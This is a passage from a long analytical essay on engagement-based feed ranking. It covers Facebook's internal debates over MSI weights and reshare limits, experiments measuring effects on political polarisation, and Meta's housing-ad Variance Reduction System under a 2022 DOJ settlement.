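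Outside researchers have since checked parts of this account, with mixed results. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds that the 2018 update had an immediate, large and lasting effect on the political share of users' feeds. Its explanation is that the update removed many little-noticed posts from non-political pages, while political posts survived because people discuss them. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) finds that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The researchers saw no such rise on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. This makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm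 a less likely explanation, but Reuning warned that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

Other evidence goes against the staff's account. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) covers Facebook posts by news outlets in six countries. Negative posts drew fewer reactions and comments than other posts, and no more shares. The pattern varied widely between outlets, so BuzzFeed's experience could be real without being typical. Negativity also isn't the same as provocation, since a report of a fatal flood starts few arguments and a cheerful boast about winning an election may start many.

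### Proposals to slow down reshares

Several proposed corrections concerned reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Such posts could go viral before Facebook had time to check them. The data scientist noted that political operatives and publishers were relying more on negativity because the algorithm favoured reshares.

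Facebook tested a limit on the depth of reshares, and an employee described the results that November in a report that Amnesty International quotes. The limit reduced several harms, including the spread of messages that called for violence, but it also reduced MSI. The employee explained that MSI fell because the metric counted sharing, "despite other core engagement measures being unmoved". The employee suggested changing the metric and recommended using the limit during crises, and perhaps a weaker form of it in ordinary times.

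In January 2020 Facebook revised the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric, partly to reduce virality. During the discussion one employee wrote that many people had spent a year trying to reduce reshares, but that "it's hard to get something shipped if it regresses MSI".

Data scientists had meanwhile turned to downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its role in ranking civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content. Facebook made this redesign in the spring of 2020, but only for those two topics.

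### The meeting with Zuckerberg

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with several proposals, including one to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts. Hagey and Horwitz quote what she wrote to colleagues afterwards: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She added that he was open to testing the idea, but that the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

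Zuckerberg allowed a test and set a condition for what would follow, rather than refusing outright. But the condition was demanding. Downstream MSI existed to increase sharing and commenting, so removing it would probably lower a metric that counts shares and comments. The depth experiment had already shown that MSI could fall while other measures of use stayed the same. If Zuckerberg had asked for no material loss of daily users, the proposal would have had a better chance.

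Amnesty International treats the memo as evidence that Zuckerberg stopped measures that might have protected people in Ethiopia, where war broke out that November. The memo doesn't quite support this. Hagey and Horwitz report that the proposal was to extend changes beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where they were already under way. Amnesty International itself notes that the memo listed Ethiopia as a place for temporary experiments. Its wider criticism, that the company put MSI before safety, has better support, because the condition Zuckerberg set for the broader change gave MSI priority.

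### The Big Levers experiment

Facebook's internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* described a plan to compare three ways of slowing harmful posts during a crisis. It is dated early March, with no year. It refers to the civic and health change as already launched, so it was written in 2020 or later, but it is unclear whether it came before or after Stepanov's meeting.

| Condition | What would change |
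|---|---|
| Reshare speed limit | Posts that move quickly down a chain of reshares slow down |
| Reshare depth demotion | Reshares at a depth of two or more reach fewer people |
| No downstream share MSI | The ranking stops using this prediction for all posts, not only civic and health posts |

Together, the three conditions would cover 3% of users for one month, with another 1% as a control group. The experiment would run in most of the countries that Facebook considered at highest risk of violence, but not in the United States. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content", as well as MSI and the number of sessions. Only the third condition would be a redesign, since the speed limit and the depth demotion are closer to patches.

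The team had a good reason to prefer measures that ignore a post's topic. A rule limited to civic posts depends on a model to recognise them, and that model missed many civic posts in the countries at risk. Because the spring 2020 fix was limited by topic, it was weakest where violence was most likely. The team also thought measures that ignore topic were easier to defend, because Facebook would be changing how all posts spread rather than judging individual ones.

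A colleague who asked whether the link between reshare depth and misinformation had been shown only in American data was told that depth demotions were already running in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had reduced inflammatory content there. The results of the experiment do not seem to have become public. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists the announcement in its directory of published documents, but no report of the results.

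### Anger at zero

The best-documented correction was to the weight of the angry reaction. At the end of 2019, all reactions still had the same weight. Facebook then reduced the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in July 2020 staff proposed reducing it further. They chose between 0 and 0.5 partly by asking the communications department which value would be easier to defend in public. The company planned to set it to zero from about October 1.

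According to Nieman Lab's summary of the Washington Post investigation, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, while their activity on Facebook did not change. A benefit with no measurable drawback is rare in this case, and it makes the earlier delay hard to justify. Facebook could not have been certain of the result, but it could have tested a zero weight much earlier, for example when its data scientists reported on angry reactions in 2019.

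Staff also discovered why some patches had done so little. When Facebook judged a post to be bad, it could halve the post's score, which usually pushed it well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to appear at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Such a penalty only reduces the score the objective produces, so it fails when that score is high enough.

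The revised metric of late 2020 also excluded single-character comments, comments that their authors deleted the same day, and each person's comments after the first 250 in a day. These rules targeted spam, but hostile comments still earned the full 15 points, so post B in the worked example would still have come first.

### Less weight for political comments

Facebook went further in 2021, but only for political content. After the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, it began testing ways to show people less of it. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) announced the tests in February and kept a public record of what followed. Stepanov had proposed a similar change to Zuckerberg the year before.

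| Date | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Reduced role for downstream MSI | Civic and health posts |
| Autumn 2020 | Angry reactions count for nothing | All posts |
| August 2021 | Tests with less weight on predicted comments and shares, more on predicted negative feedback | Political posts, some users |
| July 2022 | Less weight on comments and shares | Political posts, worldwide |
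| April 2023 | More weight on users' survey answers | Political posts |
| January 2025 | End of the general reduction in political content | Political posts |

Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of ranking, told the Journal that the disadvantages of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics. The integrity team had been making a similar argument since 2019.

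Peretti and the Polish party had complained that hostile posts did better than constructive ones. But in July 2022 Stepanov and Gupta judged the new weights against a different aim, and considered them a success because they reduced the amount of political content people saw. This reduction does not necessarily make the remaining political content less hostile, and it also affects people who want to follow an election or organise a campaign.

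According to two summaries of a later Wall Street Journal investigation, in The Washington Times (2023) and Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, Facebook at one stage entirely stopped using comments and reshares to rank civic posts, going further than it had announced. Views of established news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and people donated less through Facebook's fundraisers. An internal analysis found that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost", and by the summer of 2022 the company had chosen a more gradual approach.

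In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. Average reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, far more than after the 2018 change, although the organisations posted no less. Over the same period, reactions to 21 other pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by 78%. The researchers therefore attribute the fall to the ranking rather than a general loss of interest in Facebook. Unlike the internal analysis, they found that low-quality sources lost the most, perhaps because they looked at a much longer period.

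In January 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, ended its policy of limiting the spread of political content. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news rose afterward, especially for low-quality outlets. The correction had applied to all users, but now applies only to those who choose to see less political content in a settings menu.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook never accepted that the 2018 change had been a mistake. A spokeswoman told CNN that it wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had always considered likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested three versions of the scale on some users before launch. In a statement to Fox Business, reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company repeated that interaction with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative.

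Facebook made its fullest argument in an internal memo from autumn 2021, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, concluding that ranking changes on one platform "cannot explain wider societal polarization". It noted that American polarisation is older than social media, a point Stray and colleagues also made, and that polarisation has fallen in some countries where many people use Facebook. It added that polarising content also circulates on private messaging apps that have no ranking. Facebook conceded that the 2018 change made people more likely to come across the posts of a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

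These points are a good reply to the view that Facebook is the main cause of political hostility. They don't rebut the staff's narrower claim that particular weights favoured certain kinds of harmful post and that different weights would favour them less.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, defended the company's decisions more directly. He accused the Journal of quoting selectively and argued that some researchers' ideas would have side effects worse than the problem they fixed. The heavy demotion of civic posts later confirmed his general point. His argument is less convincing for the two corrections whose effects are known in some detail. Setting the weight of the anger reaction to zero did not reduce activity, and limiting the depth of reshares reduced MSI but not the other core measures of engagement. No publicly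 available data show how large the trade-off was for the broad removal of downstream MSI, the proposal that mattered most in April 2020.

### How far the leaked documents can be trusted

Haugen's documents are authentic, and Facebook disputed their interpretation more than their contents, but they are a selection. The Journalist's Resource describes the archive that Harvard opened to registered users in 2023 as roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents. Many are screenshots of staff talking to each other on the company's internal message board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. A confident comment there may come from an expert who ran the experiment or from someone in another department with an opinion. Even the public version of the series of notes reviewing MSI is incomplete, because Cameron and colleagues withheld two parts as too sensitive.

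The documents are good evidence of what the weights were, which corrections staff proposed and what they told their superiors, so they strongly support the conclusion that Facebook knew of a probable harm by the end of 2018. They are weaker evidence of motive. Stepanov's memo is one participant's summary of a meeting, and Zuckerberg may have had reasons she did not write down. According to Gizmodo Australia, Haugen's lawyers alleged in a complaint to the American securities regulator that Zuckerberg misled investors in 2018 when he said that Facebook would put meaningful interactions before engagement. But the training videos and memos suggest that the company wanted both, and the complaint alone proves nothing about his intentions.

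The documents provide the least evidence about the ranking change's effect on society. In Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), scholars asked for access so that they could work out where the internal research was conclusive. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) finds that changes in how people engaged with news may be related to the 2018 weights, but that establishing the weights' exact role would take more detailed data. The tests that staff described counted misinformation, violent posts and angry reactions. To find out whether the ranking made people dislike their political opponents more, researchers would have to change people's feeds and then survey them.

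## Experiments that changed the feed and measured polarisation

Academics working with Meta ran experiments that changed users' feeds and measured polarisation on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Others have since run similar experiments on X and Reddit without the companies' help. The results bear mainly on the fourth premise of the argument for redesign, that a different design would reduce the harm at a proportionate cost. A ranking might favour hostile posts without changing how readers feel about their political opponents, in which case a new ranking would not improve those feelings either.

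Most of these experiments use a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100, as in the Lantern example. Some researchers report only the rating of the other party. Others report the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties, which also narrows when people rate their own party less warmly.

### The 2020 election studies

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, newest posts first, for a randomly chosen group of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. A control group kept the usual feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

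Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, neither their polarisation nor their other political attitudes had detectably changed.

Two companion experiments on Facebook made narrower changes. One removed reshared posts from the feed, and the other reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess. Some Facebook staff had spent years trying to limit reshares. The result doesn't refute them, because they worried mostly about misinformation and calls for violence, not about how readers felt towards the other party.

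Garcia (2023) concluded in a Nature commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the studies show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. That is a fair reading of these particular changes, but Meta's role is a reason for some caution. The company funded the chronological study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the study's later critics works. Meta also operated both feeds, so the academics depended on the company to know what the usual feed was doing.

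### Sixty-three emergency changes

The control group probably saw less untrustworthy news than Facebook's users normally do. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, which the 2023 paper did not report. In a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. The share stayed lower from 3 November until early March, a period that includes the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment.

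Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, then without them it would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's share, or 22% lower. The changes would have needed to cut the share by about 41% to account for the whole difference. This calculation is rough because it mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy" and because a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Still, based on the critics' own figure, the ranked feed would probably have shown less untrustworthy content without the changes, though by a smaller margin.

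Science published the criticism in September 2024 alongside a letter from the original authors and an editorial, as Courthouse News reported. The 2023 paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but it did not mention the changes to Facebook's algorithm. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had said publicly that it changed its algorithm in that period, but that the researchers had not discussed the matter widely.

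Bagchi and colleagues measured news viewing, not attitudes, so none of this settles the question of polarisation. They argue that some of the paper's other results might also have been different under the normal ranking. This is possible but hard to check, because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (Jackson, 2024) argues that the public should know more.

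The 24% drop is also some evidence that Facebook could reduce the reach of untrustworthy news by changing its ranking. The company later reversed the changes, and Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said the reason was growth.

### What people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested a common defence of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They studied Twitter without the company's involvement, and recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that the engagement ranking put first for each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

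Milli and colleagues found that political tweets from the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary). Ranked tweets overall expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. Reading the political ones made people feel worse about the other side by 0.17 SD and better about their own by 0.08 SD. Users did not prefer the ranked feed's political tweets.

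For each tweet, the survey also asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics.

One redesign would rank content by users' stated preferences, using a model trained to predict their survey answers. Participants at a workshop with 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already do this to some extent, and that it can make users more likely to stay. This suggests that companies would lose little by making the change, although they still rank mainly by engagement.

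But in Milli and colleagues' audit, people rated single tweets moments after reading them, and nobody used the third feed. The audit is good evidence that the ranking selected more hostile tweets and that such tweets briefly make people feel worse, but it cannot show whether seeing them for a year makes anyone more polarised.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI summarised, helps to explain why engagement and preference diverge. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the posts the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

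People's likes and reposts mostly fitted their values, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X's ranking gives them much more weight than likes, so the reply weight, which Lantern's developer lowered, is worth testing. The mechanism remains a hypothesis, because the labelled reactions came from only 149 people and, as Epstein and colleagues say, it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

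### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can change a feed without the platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, describes how the extension captures the posts as they arrive, sends them to a model that scores them, and displays them in a new order. The main weakness is that researchers can't see every post the platform might have shown, so they mostly rearrange the posts its ranking has already chosen.

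Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four, about one in ten, counted as hostile.

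The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, were studied for ten days, with the first three as a baseline. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants. In the other, it added hostile posts for half of the 529 participants.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party, next day | 95% confidence interval |
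|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because chance is less likely to produce effects in the predicted directions in two separate experiments. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness that participants reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

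Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their study doesn't rule out a loss large enough to matter to X. With hostile posts lower in the feed, the rate of likes was 4.15% instead of 4.96%, and the rate of reposts was 0.46% instead of 0.74%. Those differences could be chance in a study of this size. If a larger test confirmed them, they would amount to a loss of 16% of likes and 38% of reposts.

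The sample was also selective. The researchers excluded about a quarter of candidates because politics made up less than 5% of their feeds, and they asked participants to use X daily on a computer. The average effect across all X users would probably be smaller.

The extension was a patch, since X's ranking still selected the posts. X could redesign the ranking to do something similar by predicting how hostile each post is and giving that prediction a negative weight in the score.

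### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of the 2020 studies in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Unlike the 2020 studies, they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, because some participants had already been using the chronological feed. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the research, and X had no part in it.

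Neither switch affected affective polarisation. The estimated effects on an index that also includes party loyalty were −0.004 SD for switching the algorithm on and 0.002 SD for switching it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on current issues 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back.

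Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. A person who later switches the algorithm off therefore still sees much of what it introduced. The explanation is plausible, but only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

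If the explanation is right, a developer could not undo the effects of years of ranking by offering users a chronological feed, because users would still follow accounts that the old ranking led them to. The explanation also supports the view that the developer's duty starts early, before users have built up their lists of followed accounts.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of new ranking methods so far. The team, led by Jonathan Stray, invited researchers to propose rankings, had a panel of judges evaluate the entries, and tested three of them alongside two of its own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people.

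One ranking shows what an objective other than engagement can look like. It orders posts and comments by this score:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging is an average of qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Persuasion covers manipulative features such as moral outrage and scapegoating, and toxicity covers insults and attacks on people's identity. To use invented numbers, a thoughtful post that scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.1 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity gets 0.5 overall, while a furious post that scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 gets −0.2. The platform's ranking still chose the first few dozen posts, and the new score only determined their order.

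The table gives each ranking's effect on an index of polarisation and on how people described their experience of the platforms. The index combines the thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation (SD) | 95% interval | User experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging up, toxic down | Reordered posts by the score above | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 | −0.016 |
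| Bridging up | Reordered posts by bridging alone | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 | −0.025 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 | −0.064 |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 | −0.010 |
| Add news | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 | −0.068 |
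| All five together | | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 | −0.038 |

All five estimates are in the same direction, but only two are clearly different from zero. One of these is for a ranking that reordered the whole feed. The other is for a ranking that added news and left the rest of the feed unchanged, which is closer to a patch. A developer with a duty to reduce polarisation could therefore argue that adding news would be enough. However, the added news made people's experience worse, which the reordering did not clearly do.

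In the combined result, the thermometer gap narrowed by 1.48 points, but the interval runs from about −3.0 to +0.1. Because that range includes zero, the figure alone isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Roughly half of the improvement in the index came from people cooling towards their own party. Some would welcome weaker party loyalty, but Lantern's developer measured warmth towards opponents, which is a different outcome.

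Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, or support for political violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The redesigned feeds had little effect on total use. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). The percentages are this large because people spent only a few minutes a day on each site through the extension. Across the three platforms, time fell by about 2%, which could be chance. The rise on X suggests that X's ranking was not maximising the time users spent there, so at least some redesigns might cost a company nothing.

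Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so the comparison is still fair, but the results come from unusually patient users.

Several foundations and donors funded the experiment, along with Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also built the classifiers for the two bridging rankings. Jigsaw had an interest in those classifiers succeeding, though the researchers had registered their main analysis in advance. None of the three platforms controlled the experiment.

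### Why the results differ

The null results came mostly from experiments that removed ranking, and the positive ones from experiments that changed what the ranking favours. A chronological feed neither promotes nor demotes hostile posts. In the 2020 experiment, it showed people more political and untrustworthy content but less incivility, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed one part of the ranking and kept the rest. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence against removing ranking as a way to reduce polarisation, but weak evidence about the effects of ranking with a different objective.

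This explanation is incomplete, because removing reshares and reducing like-minded sources were also selective changes, and neither detectably changed attitudes. But they selected posts by how they arrived or who sent them, not by how hostile they were, so an angry post from a followed account would have stayed in the feed under either change.

The studies also disagree less than the headlines suggest. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect from switching the algorithm on, but their p-value implies an interval of very roughly −0.04 to +0.03 SD. The effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, −0.027 SD, falls inside that interval, so the two results can be compatible, although the studies used somewhat different indices.

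The experiments' different lengths make them harder to compare. Short studies can miss slow effects, yet the ten-day experiment found a larger effect than the three-month and six-month ones. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the change ended, so some of the extra warmth may have been as brief as the relief from anger. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough to capture a lasting effect, since users usually adapt to a new ranking in about three months. That seems reasonable for habits such as how long people scroll, but feelings about political parties form over decades, and no experiment has lasted even two years.

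The most important limitation is that every experiment changed what participants saw but not what everyone else posted. The Polish and Spanish parties that complained to Facebook said its ranking had made them write harsher posts. If they were right, those posts reached both the experimental and control groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the damage. An experiment on individual users can measure the effect of reading different posts, but not how a different ranking would change what politicians and publishers write.

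Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if the feed changes for all users, because people would then change what they post, and because their extension did not cover phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They are probably right about phones. How people would change their posts is harder to predict. Some would write more constructively, while others would learn which phrases earn a high bridging score or post their angry content on a rival platform.

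### What a point or two is worth

Effects of this size are close to nothing for one person, and neither the user nor their friends would notice them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the average gap between people's ratings of the two parties was about 40 points, with a standard deviation of 35. If the new rankings do narrow that gap by 1.48 points, a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen person without one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect.

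If the gaps follow a bell curve, and extreme partisans are people who rate their own party at least 90 points above the other, the same shift of 1.48 points would reduce their share of the population from about 7.9% to 7.3%. Among Lantern's 40 million users, that is roughly 240,000 fewer extreme partisans. The true number could be much higher or lower, because an average does not show whether everyone moved slightly or a few people moved a lot.

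Researchers often compare such effects with the long-term trend. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so 1.48 points equals about two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues similarly put their effect at about three years. These comparisons convey size but can mislead, because they don't show that feeds caused the trend or that a platform could repeat the gain every few years. The 1.48 points is about 6% of the whole rise of some 24 points.

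Other methods reduce polarisation more per person. Stray and colleagues cite a review of such methods, most of them single sessions, that found an average improvement of 5.4 points. But organisers have to recruit people for each session and the effect may fade, whereas a ranking reaches every user each time they open the app.

The practical benefit of the points is less certain. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting violence or undemocratic acts, and support for violence did not fall in their own experiment. If warmer feelings don't change what people do, H in the cost-benefit comparison is small and the case for redesign is weak. But if they make people slightly more willing to accept an election result, a change in even 1% of a large electorate could matter.

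A 2% loss of time is small enough that even a modest benefit would justify it. But the evidence is still too weak to show that any particular platform owes its users one of these rankings. It does give platforms reason to investigate, and they could do this much better than outsiders by testing a new ranking on phones, with the full stock of posts, and for whole regions at once so that authors have time to adapt. A developer that knows of these results but has not run such a test has a well-founded suspicion and a duty to investigate it, as Lantern's developer did before its experiment.

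## Meta's housing advertisements: a redesign with numerical targets

In 2022 Meta agreed with the American government to redesign another of its systems, the one that chooses who sees housing advertisements. The harm in this case is easier to measure than political hostility. If women make up half of the people an advertiser wants to reach but receive only 30% of the displays, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the two sides can agree on how small it has to become. The law was also fairly clear, since the Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertisements on grounds such as race, sex and religion.

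### How an ad for everyone reaches mainly one group

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults in one city, and sets a budget. Meta then decides which of those adults see the ad. Whenever there is room for an ad on someone's screen, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

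total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid for each person on the landlord's behalf. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is a rating of the ad's text and images.

Suppose the bid is 10, the quality score is 0.02, and the model predicts that women will click 2% of the time and men 1%. The ad is worth 0.22 in an auction for a woman and 0.12 in an auction for a man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.15 in both, every woman sees the ad and no man does. Real bids and predictions vary too much for such a complete split, but the example shows how an auction with one winner can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees an ad. This can happen even if nobody tells the system to exclude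 men and its predictions are accurate.

Prices can have a similar effect. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will be shown more often to men, even if both sexes are equally interested in the flat.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, demonstrated this kind of skew on Facebook. The study compared pairs of ads to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's targeting. An ad's budget and content each significantly affected who saw it, even when the targeting was highly inclusive. The researchers traced the skew partly to market effects and partly to Facebook's predictions about which ads were relevant to whom.

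The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and formally charged the company in March 2019. The paper appeared the following month, so it cannot have prompted the charge, but it gave the public independent evidence for the claim that ad delivery itself was skewed.

Facebook had meanwhile tried a narrower remedy. In a March 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, it agreed to stop offering housing advertisers targeting options that described protected groups. It also modified a tool called Lookalike Audience, which found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience. Imana and colleagues cite a later audit that found the modified tool was still demographically biased, probably because other facts about a person, such as the pages they follow, can correlate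 with race or sex. Limits on targeting also could not solve the delivery problem, which arises after the advertiser has chosen an audience.

### The settlement of June 2022

The Department of Justice sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes a complaint that challenged the targeting options, the Special Ad Audience tool and the delivery algorithms. The complaint alleged that Meta had deliberately used protected traits to classify people, and that its algorithms had a disparate impact, meaning they affected groups differently whether or not anyone intended it. Meta denied wrongdoing and the court made no finding, so the case did not decide whether the old system was illegal.

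The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of the year and keep its existing limits on targeting. Meta also had to build a "Variance Reduction System" to make the people who saw a housing ad more closely match its target audience in sex and estimated race. The redesign mattered more than the civil penalty of $115,054, which was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but trivial for a company of Meta's size.

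The settlement didn't specify how well the new system had to work. It gave the two sides until December to agree on targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the department could take Meta to court, which put some pressure on Meta to offer targets the department would accept. In January 2023, after a short extension, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the judge that the two sides had agreed, so the settlement would run until 27 June 2026.

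During that time the court could enforce the agreement and settle disputes about what data Meta had to hand over. Meta had to report its results every four months to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the department's consent. If Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the parties could start a dispute procedure that might end before the judge.

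### Inside the Variance Reduction System

The system does not try to show every ad to equal numbers of men and women. It tries to match the mix of people who could have seen the ad, in five steps:

1. The advertiser labels an ad as housing, which switches the system on. Meta also checks for housing ads that lack the label.
2. Meta samples the eligible audience, which consists of people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. The sample is normally about 6,000 people. Someone who saw 300 ads counts three times as much as someone who saw 100, because heavy users would see more of any ad.
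3. Meta works out the make-up of this audience. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal code, with a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. A person counts as a member of a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. Meta then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work back from the totals to one person's estimated race.
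4. While the ad runs, the system repeatedly compares the groups' shares of its impressions with their shares of the eligible audience. An impression is one display of an ad to one person.
5. A model decides whether to raise or lower the ad's bid for each potential viewer. It receives the latest comparison and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. The summary must still carry some related information, or the model could not shift the mix.

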